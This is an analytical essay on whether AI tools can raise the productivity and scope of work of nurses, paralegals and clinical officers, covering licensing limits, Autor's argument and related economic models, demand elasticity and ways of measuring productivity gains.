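# Whether AI can raise the productivity and reach of nurses, paralegals and legal assistants

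## The jobs, the tools and the argument in question

Registered nurses, paralegals, legal assistants and, in Kenya and some other countries, clinical officers hold mid-skill professional jobs, which require formal training or certification, but less than a doctor or lawyer needs. Much of their work depends on someone more senior. A hospital nurse gives the drug a physician has prescribed, and a paralegal drafts the contract a lawyer will be responsible for. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can now supply part of the senior person's knowledge. They can answer clinical and legal questions, draft documents and comment on a particular case, and a nurse or paralegal can consult one in the middle of a task.

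Economists disagree about how AI will affect nurses, paralegals and legal assistants. Some expect it to help them do more work and take on tasks that only doctors and lawyers do today, so that more people get care or legal help and the jobs improve. Others expect it to let employers fill the jobs for less pay or replace the workers. The labour economist David Autor made the hopeful case in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), an essay that the magazine Noema ran as *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. Whether his argument applies to nurses and paralegals depends partly on what they do now and what the law bars them from doing.

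### What the workers do, and what they may not do

Registered nurses held about 3.4 million jobs in the United States in 2024, 59 per cent of them in hospitals, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*, a profile in its handbook of occupations. They assess patients, take histories, record observations, give medicines and treatments, operate and monitor equipment, contribute to care plans, and teach families what to do at home. To enter the job, they need a bachelor's degree in nursing, an associate's degree (a lower college qualification) or a diploma, usually from a hospital. All three include supervised clinical experience, and every nurse must then pass an examination and obtain a state licence. The handbook lists the bachelor's degree as typical, but *Registered nurses*, a factsheet from the bureau's survey of job requirements, shows that an associate's degree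 was the minimum requirement for 61.7 per cent of registered nurses in 2025.

Diagnosis and prescribing separate medicine from nursing. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Registered Nurse Scope of Practice* explains that professional nursing in Texas includes neither medical diagnosis nor the prescription of treatment. New York's *Definition of practice of nursing*, on the State Senate's website, describes registered nurses as "diagnosing and treating human responses" to health problems and carrying out the regimens that physicians and other authorised clinicians prescribe. The state's *Article 139* adds that this kind of diagnosing is distinct from a medical diagnosis. Roughly, a nurse may establish that a patient is struggling to breathe and act on it within the plan of care, but someone else names the disease and chooses the drug.

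That person is often a nurse practitioner, a registered nurse who has a graduate degree, usually a master's, and has passed a national certification exam. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nurse Anesthetists, Nurse Midwives, and Nurse Practitioners* lists 320,400 nurse practitioner jobs in 2024. In most states, nurse practitioners may diagnose, order tests and prescribe, and many work independently. Their median pay was $129,210 in May 2024, compared with $93,600 for registered nurses.

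In Kenya, clinical officers complete a three-year diploma or a four-year degree and then a year's internship, according to *The status and future of emergency care in the Republic of Kenya*. Doctors study for six years before their internship. Under the *Clinical Officers (Training, Registration and Licensing) Act*, a licensed officer may examine and diagnose patients, order laboratory tests and scans, prescribe treatment, and perform procedures within the scope of the officer's training. After three years under a senior colleague, an officer may apply to open a private practice. Linley (2024), in *Family Health Clinical Officers*, counts 25,000 clinical officers and 13,000 doctors in Kenya in 2020, with a larger share of the officers working in rural areas. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care, although their basic training covers it only briefly. About a tenth have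 specialist training, most often in anaesthesia or paediatrics, according to *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems*.

A Kenyan clinical officer already has powers that a registered nurse in Texas lacks. A tool that suggests diagnoses might improve the officer's decisions, but the law would limit how the nurse could use it, however well it worked.

Paralegals work under a third arrangement, in which they may do nearly any legal work if a lawyer takes responsibility for it. They investigate facts, research law, organise files, draft correspondence and contracts, file court papers and help at trial. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* counts 376,200 jobs in 2024, about three quarters of them in legal services, with median pay of $61,010, compared with $151,160 for lawyers. Most entrants have an associate's degree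 or a certificate in paralegal studies. Certification is optional, and some employers hire people with no legal education and train them on the job. "Legal assistant" is largely an older name for the same occupation. The bureau counts the two together, and the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' body, dropped the term from its definition of a paralegal in 2020.

The American Bar Association's *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018) let a lawyer delegate to a paralegal any task the lawyer would normally perform, unless a law or rule forbids it. The lawyer must supervise the work and remains responsible for it. The lawyer cannot delegate responsibility for taking on the client, setting the fee, or the legal opinion the client receives. States differ on other tasks. Guidance in Connecticut and Florida allows a paralegal to handle a property closing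 without a lawyer present if the paralegal gives no advice, whereas Georgia's Supreme Court treats closing the sale as the practice of law.

A paralegal who gives legal advice or representation without a licence commits the offence of unauthorised practice of law. The North Carolina State Bar's *Guidelines on the Use of Paralegals* (2010) reserve for lawyers the giving of advice, the interpretation of documents for a client and, with exceptions, appearances in court. Social Security disability claims are one exception, since federal rules let non-lawyers represent the claimant. The ban applies "regardless of the apparent competence displayed by a paralegal", so software that makes a paralegal better informed does not change what the paralegal may do. The lawyer must also be competent to do the delegated work and may not rely on the paralegal's knowledge instead.

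### The tools, and two things they might change

Ambient documentation software drafts the record of a clinical encounter from its audio, for the clinician to check. Decision support software advises workers but leaves the decision to them. It might warn a ward nurse that a patient's readings are worsening, or suggest to a clinical officer a diagnosis missing from the notes. Drafting and research assistants, mostly LLMs with access to a body of law or the firm's own files, look up statutes and cases, summarise documents and write first drafts of letters, contracts and court forms. One product may combine all of these. Such software is an expertise-embedding tool to the extent that it supplies expert knowledge or judgement to the person doing the task, so plain dictation software, which only transcribes speech, does not count.

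Such tools can raise a worker's productivity, extend the worker's reach, or both. Productivity is output for a given amount of labour. Reach is the range of tasks a worker can competently and lawfully do, and the number of people the worker serves as a result. If ambient documentation takes half an hour off a nurse's charting, her productivity at charting has risen, but the tasks she is permitted to do haven't changed. If decision support allows a clinical officer at a rural clinic to treat a patient who would otherwise have had to travel to a hospital, the officer's reach has grown, even if the consultation took longer than usual.

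Higher productivity does not automatically extend reach. Nurses who spend less time charting will reach more patients only if the hospital uses the saved time for that. Lawyers have to review paralegals' finished work, so paralegals who draft twice as fast may only add to the work waiting for the lawyer's review.

### Autor's argument

Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a particular task requires, and argues that it earns a premium when it is both necessary and scarce. He compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both work to prevent collisions. In 2022, US controllers earned a median of $132,250 and crossing guards $33,380. Most controllers could fill in as crossing guards at once, but a guard would need years of education and apprenticeship to become a controller.

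On his account, earlier computers changed which expertise was scarce. Conventional software carries out explicit rules quickly, cheaply and without error, so it took over work that people could write down as a procedure, and the clerical and production jobs built on such procedures shrank. Most professional work could not be automated this way because experts cannot fully state the rules they follow. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Doctors still chose treatments and lawyers still shaped briefs, but they had cheaper information to work from. Computers thus complemented these workers, making their labour more valuable, but substituted for clerks. People who would once have become clerks went into cleaning, food service and security, where the extra supply of workers held down wages that were already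 low.

AI could reverse this, Autor argues, because it learns from examples instead of following written rules and so acquires some of the tacit knowledge that kept expert decisions scarce. With that knowledge available as "real-time guidance and guardrails", more people could make such decisions. He does not number his premises, but the argument needs five:

1. AI can supply judgement about individual cases as well as apply rules.
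2. Workers with foundational training can use that judgement to do higher-stakes tasks that now belong to doctors, lawyers and other elite experts.
3. The worker stays necessary, because the tool cannot safely do the whole job alone.
4. Institutions, chiefly licensing law and professional training, permit the change.
5. Demand for the services is large enough for jobs and pay to hold up while each worker produces more.

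Trials can test whether AI gives sound advice and whether trained workers use it well. It is harder to settle whether the workers will still be needed, because the answer changes as the tool improves. Even a perfect tool could fail, because the technology doesn't determine whether workers are allowed to do more or whether there is demand for the extra work.

The condition Autor discusses most is foundational training, the prior knowledge a worker needs to use such a tool safely and to notice when it is wrong. A pneumatic nail gun, he writes, saves a roofer time but could impale a home hobbyist. He then imagines replacing the fuse box in his own nineteenth-century house by following a YouTube video, though he has never handled electrical pliers. Partway through, he finds that his fuse box does not quite match the one in the video, and he risks a shock or a fire whether he carries on or turns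 back. The same video could have helped an electrician. Similarly, an experienced medical worker might learn to use a new type of catheter with AI guidance. An untrained adult following instructions might also succeed, but only as long as the procedure matched them.

The same condition also matters for pay. If a tool let anyone make a nurse's or doctor's decisions, that expertise would no longer be scarce or earn a premium. Autor calls this the devaluation of expertise and regards it as the real danger AI poses to the labour market. If a tool works well only in trained hands, the training is still worth paying for. His optimism about pay therefore depends on AI being good enough to help nurses but not good enough to let untrained people make the same decisions.

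Autor does not say how much training is enough, and his examples don't settle it. The video fails because it shows someone else's fuse box. An LLM can take in a photograph of the user's own and answer questions about it, and the better it handles unusual cases, the less the user has to know. Autor grants that AI is more than YouTube for professionals. Even full professional training may not be enough. In one experiment he cites, radiologists, who are physicians, diagnosed no better with AI assistance. He attributes this to their not understanding when to trust it, and his remedy is further training in using the tool.

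The argument is also somewhat inconsistent about whom it is meant to help. Autor hopes for better jobs for workers without college degrees, but his main precedent for giving doctors' tasks to other workers is the nurse practitioner, who needs a master's degree and whom he describes as an elite decision-maker. Registered nurses, paralegals and clinical officers with diplomas are closer to the middle, but most of them have some post-secondary education, so the essay offers little to workers who have none.

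Autor argues mostly from history about whether workers will stay necessary. Some tools have replaced their users' expertise, as navigation apps did with London cab drivers' memorised knowledge of the streets. Others have created new expertise, such as that of air traffic controllers, who could do little more than watch the sky without radar and two-way radio. He expects AI mainly to "advise, coach and alert" people who make the decisions, and he thinks hands-on work in unpredictable places will stay beyond robots for a long time. The history shows that a tool can have either effect, but not which effect a particular tool will have on a particular job. The limits of robots also don't protect paralegals, whose work consists largely of text.

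Nurse practitioners gained their powers only after their founders had built training programmes, set up certification and fought the doctors' lobby over the law, and he gives these changes more credit than information technology. He writes that demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless" and should rise further as AI lowers costs. He does not mention law there, although he elsewhere includes legal expertise among the services that AI could make cheaper. He also cites agriculture as a case where demand ran out. It employed about 35 per cent of American workers in 1900 and around 1 per cent in 2022, after a century of rising productivity. He gives no reason in the essay to think that demand for legal documents would keep growing like demand for healthcare rather than run out as it did in agriculture.

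Autor writes that his thesis is "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". Employers, governments, professions and workers will decide how people use AI, and he allows that they may decide badly. He also concedes that automation has recently been outpacing the creation of new work, and that the people who lose from AI are unlikely to be the ones who gain. His thesis is hard to refute because it claims only what is attainable. A fall in paralegal hiring, for example, would not disprove it. Evidence against it would show either that trained workers cannot do higher-stakes tasks safely even with good tools, or that the tools do just as well without the workers.

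### What has changed since early 2024

In the essay, Autor called AI untrustworthy with facts and numbers and said that it does not respect rules. This made it the opposite of conventional software, because it was strong on judgement and weak on procedure. That was a fair description of the chatbots of the time. The leading models of late 2026 still make factual errors, sometimes confidently, but they handle advanced mathematics and long programming tasks, and they can run a calculation or consult a document instead of relying on recall as earlier models did. A single system can now do much of the rule-bound work that computers took over from clerks, as well as much of the work requiring judgement that was still left to professionals.

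The revision strengthens the premise that AI can supply judgement, since a tool that cannot count is of little use for advice about a drug dose or a filing deadline, but it weakens the premise that the worker remains necessary. In 2024 one could argue that a nurse or paralegal was needed to catch the tool's elementary mistakes. As those mistakes become rarer, the case for the worker has to rest on physical care, knowledge of the patient or client that never reaches the record, legal responsibility, and the ability to catch the remaining errors, which are likely to be harder to spot. Models also now work as agents that carry out long sequences of steps by themselves, which goes beyond advising, coaching and alerting.

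When discussing robots, Autor pointed to the failure of the leading technology companies to deliver autonomous driving, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Driving is still a much narrower task than turning a frail patient in bed or placing a catheter, so his broader point about hands-on work mostly holds for nurses.

### Producing more and being better off

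People discussing AI at work often confuse whether the tools make workers more productive with whether they make workers better off. Suppose ten paralegals prepare 1,000 files a year and a drafting assistant doubles what each can prepare. Their productivity has doubled, however many files clients bring. If clients bring the same 1,000 files, the firm needs only five paralegals. If lower fees attract 2,000 files, all ten keep their jobs, but their pay depends on whether the firm could hire less trained people to use the same software.

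In its August 2025 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to make paralegals more efficient at research and preparing documents, which may reduce demand for them. It projects a gain of just 600 paralegal jobs over the decade to 2034. For registered nurses, it projects 166,100 more jobs, a rise of 5 per cent, because an older population will need more care. These are projections rather than observed results, but they show how the same gain in efficiency can affect employment differently in two occupations with different demand.

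Workers can also be better off without producing more. A nurse who finishes her records before her shift ends and goes home on time has gained a benefit that patient counts don't measure. If her hospital instead uses the saved half hour to assign her another patient, she becomes more productive but may well prefer the old arrangement.

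## When a tool raises the value of a job and when it lowers it

Economists often gauge an occupation's exposure to AI by counting how many of its tasks the software could do. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that it also matters which tasks those are. A worker who loses the easy parts of a job may end up with better-paid work, but losing the hard parts may leave them with work almost anybody could do.

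Computers transformed the work of both accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks, who checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their average hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Most economic theories would predict similar changes in the two jobs, because both were full of work that programmers could write down as rules.

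Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the work that remained. Accounting clerks who no longer did the bookkeeping still had to solve problems that required training, while inventory clerks who no longer did the record-keeping and pricing mostly counted, stocked and weighed goods.

### How the model works

Their model ranks all tasks by the expertise they require. A worker can do every task at or below her level and none above it. Each occupation bundles tasks of different levels, and its workers must be able to do every task that machines don't. The paper doesn't model why tasks are bundled, but it gives an everyday example. Professionals file their own travel expenses, though the task needs no professional skill, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

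To enter an occupation, a worker must therefore be able to do the hardest task in it that people still perform. Someone who can do only nine of its ten tasks produces nothing. Every occupation also includes some generic tasks, which any adult can do but machines, by assumption, cannot.

Let e be a worker's expertise, φ the level of the hardest task in an occupation, and I the level up to which machines can do the work. While I is below φ, only workers whose e is at least φ can do the job. As I rises, machines take over more of the easier tasks, the workers spend their time on the rest, and their pay goes up. Once I reaches φ, machines do everything that used to need expertise, and anyone can do what is left. Pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work, and new workers come in. A technology that improves steadily can therefore raise pay in an occupation for years and then cut it.

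Autor and Thompson argue that automating easy tasks raises pay and shrinks the pool of qualified workers, while automating hard tasks lowers pay and expands the pool. It is not obvious why the pool would shrink, because removing easy tasks disqualifies nobody who could already do the hardest one. In the formal model, employment in such an occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe a more realistic process, in which the work becomes more complex and the less expert workers drop out. An office can keep a clerk who is weak at the hard part of the job as long as it has plenty of easy work to give her.

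### The test on 303 occupations

The model was tested with a measure of expertise based on the wording of official job descriptions, so that it would not simply reflect pay or schooling. Specialists coin short words for things they deal with constantly and other people rarely meet. An economist, for example, says "elasticity" where a layperson would need a whole sentence. A task therefore counts as expert if its description uses words that are rare and confined to a few subjects. "Pernicious" is rare too, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and literature, so it indicates little specialised knowledge.

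Autor and Thompson took the frequency and spread of words from a guide based on 60,000 samples of school and college reading. They corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words familiar to American fourth-graders, then averaged the scores over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. The index tracks pay fairly well. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the index paid roughly 36 per cent more, and the link persisted after controlling for education.

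Some of the index's scores are also odd. Managers score low on tasks such as preparing plans because the task descriptions are vague. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, though they earn less than half as much per hour. These results are a reason to be cautious about using the index in healthcare, where fairly simple tasks often have technical names.

The researchers then compared job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Because the wording had changed almost everywhere, they used a language model to turn each task description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and matched tasks whose numbers were close. They counted unmatched old tasks as removed and unmatched new tasks as added. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating a keypunch and started entering data into computers.

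Across 303 occupations covering nearly all US employment, pay and employment moved as the model implies. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise of an occupation's tasks went with an 18 per cent rise in pay relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall in employment of about 5 per cent over a decade. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations whose range of tasks grew by 10 per cent had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent higher employment. This mildly supports the idea that nurses and paralegals could gain by taking on more tasks.

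In a lecture also called *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of proofreaders, who lost mainly their less expert tasks. Their pay rose by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, and their numbers fell sharply.

These are averages over occupations that differed in many other ways. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for only about 3.5 per cent of the variation in pay growth and 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

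To get closer to cause and effect, the authors looked at routine tasks, which made up half of all listed tasks in 1977 and about a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how its expertise would have changed if every routine task in the 1977 description had disappeared. By this measure, expertise should have risen for accounting clerks and fallen for payroll clerks, though the two had started at similar pay. The calculation uses no information from after 1977, yet it predicted which occupations would gain or lose pay.

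For employment, the same test gave a clear result only after the authors dropped four occupations that had nearly collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. They dropped these occupations because such cases contradict the assumption that every job contains something machines cannot do. That is defensible for a study of occupations that survived, but it makes the result less reassuring for a paralegal who wants to know whether her own occupation will survive.

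The pay figures also need care because they are averages for whoever held the job at the time. If the worst-paid accounting clerks left, the average would have risen without anyone getting a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real increases but found the data too imprecise. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

### A paralegal's filing and research

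A paralegal's job might consist of filing and legal research. A new employee can learn the filing in a few days, but learning the research takes a certificate or long practice. The firm needs people who can do both, so the research requirement limits whom it can hire and keeps pay higher.

Suppose software takes over a paralegal's filing. She now does research all day, which is the work the firm values her for. The job is no easier to qualify for, and her pay should rise if the firm has a use for the extra research. But a legal assistant who did mostly filing and a little research may no longer fit the job, and a firm that hires people without legal education and trains them on the job may have less simple work to start them on.

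If the software takes over the research instead, anyone who can keep documents in order can do the remaining work. The firm no longer has a reason to pay experienced paralegals for knowing how to find a precedent, so their wages fall towards those of other clerical workers. In the model, the firm also hires more people, because its service becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it, but an actual firm may not have any additional filing for them to do.

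Automating research is seldom this simple, because someone has to check that the cases exist and that they apply to the client. If the paralegal does the checking, it becomes her hardest remaining task and may take as much knowledge as the research did. If the supervising lawyer does it, the paralegal is left with only the filing. The same software could raise or lower the value of the paralegal's job depending on who does the checking. The model cannot represent this because in it a machine does either all of a task or none of it.

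Charting is usually easier for a hospital nurse than recognising from a patient's breathing and speech that he is getting worse. If a tool does the charting, her remaining work is the judgement and the hands-on care. Her work would be closer to a nursing aide's if the tool instead made the judgement and told her what to do. Her pay would probably not fall straight away, because the law would still require a licence for much of that work. Licences can keep the pool of workers small even after the work stops requiring expertise, and the model does not include them.

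### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, which they illustrate mostly with the work of electricians.

| Type | What it does | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
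|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers faster at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Uncertain, because higher output can push prices down |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine already in use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automating | Takes over tasks that workers did | A robot that installs cable | Lowers it |
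| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Raises it |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do the tasks of more expert ones | A device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Raises it for the newcomers, may lower it for those who did the task before |

Most products combine several types. Only creating new tasks counts as pro-worker without reservation, because the workers who take them up displace nobody.

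Expertise-levelling is the type that matters most for nurses and paralegals. The paper's example is the pulse oximeter. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to require someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician can now read the figure from a device in seconds. This makes the medical technician's work more valuable and lowers the value of the work of those who used to share the task, unless they can move on to something harder, as a doctor might with more complex cases.

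The same thing happened to taxi drivers on a much larger scale. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets and, in most places, to hold a taxi licence. Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. Over that period, drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for all workers. Established drivers lost, but many of the newcomers presumably preferred driving to their other options. Acemoglu and colleagues do not call the technology pro-worker or claim that it was bad overall.

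This qualifies the hope in Autor's 2024 essay that AI would let more people do expert work. Acemoglu and colleagues still expect AI to let nurse practitioners do some of doctors' tasks and paralegals some of lawyers', but they class this as levelling, which has losers as well as winners. Nurses and paralegals could gain as newcomers to doctors' and lawyers' work, but they could also lose as incumbents in their own jobs. A tool good enough to let a paralegal draft what a lawyer used to draft may also let a receptionist, or the client, draft what the paralegal used to. Experienced nurses could face the same competition from new graduates.

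As in the 2024 essay, a tool's effect on the value of a job depends largely on how much training the worker still needs. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast two hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. One directs an untrained person step by step, which makes certified mechanics unnecessary and lowers their pay. The other suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then take on rarer faults. Even that tool may expose experienced mechanics to competition from beginners.

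Acemoglu and colleagues give several real examples, including one close to legal research. Examiners at the US patent office use an AI search tool to find earlier inventions that resemble the one in an application. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because searching is a supporting task for examiners, whose main expertise is evaluating the results. They add that the tool may merely save labour if it only speeds up existing work. If a paralegal's most expert task is searching, similar software would take away the part of the job that supports her pay.

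Experiments do not settle who will benefit from AI in the labour market, even if they show that beginners gain more than experts. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that experimenters give juniors and seniors the same task, whereas employers give them different ones. At a law firm, a first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner develops strategy and looks after clients, and AI can do more of the drafting than of the partner's work. A tool could therefore help juniors more than seniors in an experiment and still replace more of the juniors' work at the office. Paralegals, who do much of a firm's routine text work, face the same risk.

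*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes two opposing effects of AI on pay. AI makes each worker more productive, which pushes pay up, and it lowers the expertise needed to enter an occupation, which brings in competitors and pushes pay down. Lichtinger reports suggestive evidence that the predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that require more expertise. If that holds, AI favours doctors and lawyers over the people who assist them. These gains are forecasts based on task ratings, though, and nobody has yet observed them in pay.

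### Gans's objection

In a blog post responding to the essay, the economist Joshua Gans argues that its definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. A pro-worker tool is supposed to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same ability makes it less scarce.

Gans's main example is education. Teaching people to read reduced the advantage of those who already could, just as an expertise-levelling tool reduces the advantage of established experts, but nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers. He sees no reason to treat software differently. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which type a tool will be. An AI assistant for teachers might make good teachers more effective, or it might level expertise by letting many more people teach well. He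 therefore argues that economists should identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels, before recommending that governments favour one kind of AI over another.

The paradox is weaker than Gans suggests, because scarcity depends on demand as well as on how many people have a skill. If a monitoring tool lets a trained nurse safely look after more patients, and is useless to anyone without her training, it expands what she can do without adding competitors. Her expertise becomes more valuable as long as hospitals want the extra monitoring. The paradox arises only when the tool gives the ability to people who lacked it, and Autor had conceded that case in 2024, when he wrote that "if everyone is an expert, no one is an expert". Gans does show that the definition covers far fewer tools than the phrase "pro-worker" suggests.

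The comparison with schooling is fair in that a tool can cost established experts some income and still be good for workers as a group, and for patients and clients. Acemoglu and colleagues do not deny this, since they call levelling ambiguous, not harmful. But a nurse keeps her degree when she changes employers, whereas if she can do a task only with her hospital's software, she loses that ability when she leaves or the hospital cancels the subscription. Schooling also spreads over decades, which gives people time to adjust, while an employer can install software in all its offices within months.

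Gans's argument is strongest on prediction, and Acemoglu and colleagues supply some of the evidence for it. They compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app Amazon uses to direct its delivery drivers. They would call only the cleaners' assistant potentially pro-worker, yet they guess that the two technologies hardly differ. The difference lies in what the employer wants, and they say they cannot forecast which use will prevail. A hospital or law firm could likewise use the same product either to give staff harder work or to hire less trained staff, so nobody can classify the product without knowing how the buyer will use it.

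The two sides disagree less about market failure than the tone of their exchange implies. Acemoglu and colleagues do name some failures, such as a US tax code that burdens hiring more heavily than investment in software. Employers may also automate the tasks of workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, because doing so shifts income to shareholders even if total output falls. But Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdotal evidence for the claim that firms underinvest in pro-worker tools, and in the working-paper version they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment". The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drew a broader conclusion from Gans's critique. Its *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* (2026) argues that millions of business decisions shape the effects of technology on jobs, and that government cannot steer them neatly. That conclusion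 does not follow from the difficulty of classifying tools, since a government can correct a lopsided tax without knowing which products will result.

### Whether people want more of the service

Even a tool that leaves workers with the expert part of their job can reduce the number of jobs if demand does not keep up with their output. Autor and Thompson assume that demand does keep up, because their model treats demand for every occupation's output as elastic, meaning that a one per cent price cut raises the quantity people buy by more than one per cent. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, rather than because few people were qualified.

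A short calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a tool multiplies each worker's output by A, wages stay the same and labour is the only cost. The cost of each unit of output then falls to 1/A of what it was. If employers pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by the same proportion. With a constant elasticity of demand e, the results are:

- New price = old price ÷ A
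- New quantity = old quantity × A^e
- New employment = old employment × A^e ÷ A = old employment × A^(e − 1)

If A is 1.25, each worker produces 25 per cent more and the price falls by 20 per cent. If the elasticity, e, is 0.5, customers buy about 12 per cent more, which is less than the gain in productivity, so employment falls by about 11 per cent. If e is 1.5, they buy about 40 per cent more and employment rises by about 12 per cent. If e is exactly 1, purchases rise as much as productivity and employment does not change.

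The formula also assumes that the tool is free, that the quality of the service stays the same and that nothing else shifts demand. An ageing population, for instance, can raise the number of nurses employed even if a tool keeps that number lower than it would otherwise be. The fixed wage is also a simplification, since employers may have to pay more to attract more workers.

The effect on employment depends on how much of the saving employers pass on to customers. If they keep half as profit, the price falls by only 10 per cent. With e at 1.5, customers then buy about 17 per cent more, and employment falls by about 6 per cent instead of rising by 12. In American healthcare, demand is even less closely tied to cost because patients seldom pay the full price themselves. Government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of US health spending in 2023, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. A hospital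 that saves on nursing may treat more patients, but that depends on its beds, its budget and what insurers will pay for, as well as on price.

For paralegals, the most problematic assumption is that labour is the only cost, because their time is only part of the cost of the legal service clients buy. If it makes up 30 per cent of that cost, a tool that makes paralegals 25 per cent more productive reduces the total by only 6 per cent. Even if the elasticity of demand, e, were 1.5 and the firm passed on the whole saving, clients would buy only about 10 per cent more, and the firm would need about 12 per cent fewer paralegals. To keep them all employed, e would have to be about 3.6.

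The assumption of constant elasticity may also be wrong for people who currently go without a lawyer. Cutting a fee from $2,000 to $1,900 might bring in almost none of them, while a simpler service at $300 might bring in many. A firm could charge that little only by changing how it delivers the service, for example by having paralegals do most of the work with AI and lawyers review it briefly.

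## What productivity means in this work and how it is measured

The employment calculations above assume that a tool makes each worker 25 per cent more productive. To find the real figure for nurses or paralegals, researchers would have to count completed cases per hour of work, with and without the tool, and check that quality had not fallen. Few studies of AI do this. Most measure how long a single task takes or use expert grades of the result, and many rely on workers' own estimates of the time they have saved.

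### Six measures of a gain

Some paralegals prepare appeals for people whose disability claims the government has refused. If their office buys an AI drafting assistant, it will want to know what it has gained.

| Measure | In the appeals office | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gain | Paralegals estimate the hours they save | Whether they find the tool useful or the work less tiring | Their actual speed |
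| Time per task | Minutes to draft an appeal | Speed at drafting | Quality, and extra work for other people |
| Graded quality | Lawyers mark the drafts | Whether the document is sound | Anything the document leaves out |
| Throughput | Appeals completed per paralegal per month | Whether saved time becomes finished work | Worse quality, or a shift to easier cases |
| Client outcome | Share of claimants who win | Whether clients are better off | The tool's own contribution, unless there are many cases |
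| Cost per case | All spending divided by completed appeals | Whether the same budget could serve more people | Quality, and costs that fall on clients |

Self-reports are easy to collect, but people judge their own speed badly. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, cite an experiment in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. In their own data, users' ratings did not reliably reflect how much effort a good result had taken. Two people who used an AI agent to plan a trip got equally good plans, though one typed and read roughly 70 times as much as the other.

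Measuring drafting time avoids this error but misses work that has moved to somebody else. Suppose a paralegal who costs $40 an hour spends six hours drafting an appeal, and a lawyer who costs $100 an hour spends one hour reviewing it. The appeal costs $340. With an AI assistant, the paralegal needs only four hours, but the lawyer needs an hour and a half because the draft is longer and its citations need checking. The software adds $10, bringing the total to $320. Drafting time has fallen by a third, but the cost of the appeal has fallen by only 6 per cent.

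Client outcomes matter most to the people the office serves, but they also depend on the judge, the medical evidence and the strength of the claim, so small trials cannot reliably detect modest improvements. If half of all appeals succeed, a study would need about 1,560 appeals with the tool and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more if each paralegal handled many of the appeals, because one person's cases tend to resemble each other. Deaths on a hospital ward are rarer than lost appeals, so studies of them usually have to be larger still.

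Throughput is the best single measure of whether workers have become more productive, as long as outcomes, or at least graded quality, have not worsened. Cost per case then shows whether the gain is worth what the office pays for it. Time per task and graded quality are weaker evidence because they cover only part of a case, and self-reports are the weakest. Better outcomes alone cannot establish a gain in productivity, since an office could win more appeals by spending twice as long on each. But any claim about reach needs evidence on outcomes, because serving more clients means little if the new ones get bad help.

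### What official statistics miss

Government statistics could in principle show AI's effect on a whole industry, but they measure the output of law firms and hospitals poorly. Statisticians usually estimate a service industry's output by dividing its revenue by an index of its prices. For law firms, this estimate can depend on how they bill.

Suppose a firm charges $100 an hour for a paralegal's time, and a tool cuts the work on a contract from ten hours to five. The client now pays $500 instead of $1,000. If the price index follows hourly rates, which have not changed, the firm's measured output halves along with its hours. Measured output per hour stays the same, although the client gets the same contract for half the labour. If the firm had charged a flat $1,000 both before and after, the tool would have doubled its measured productivity.

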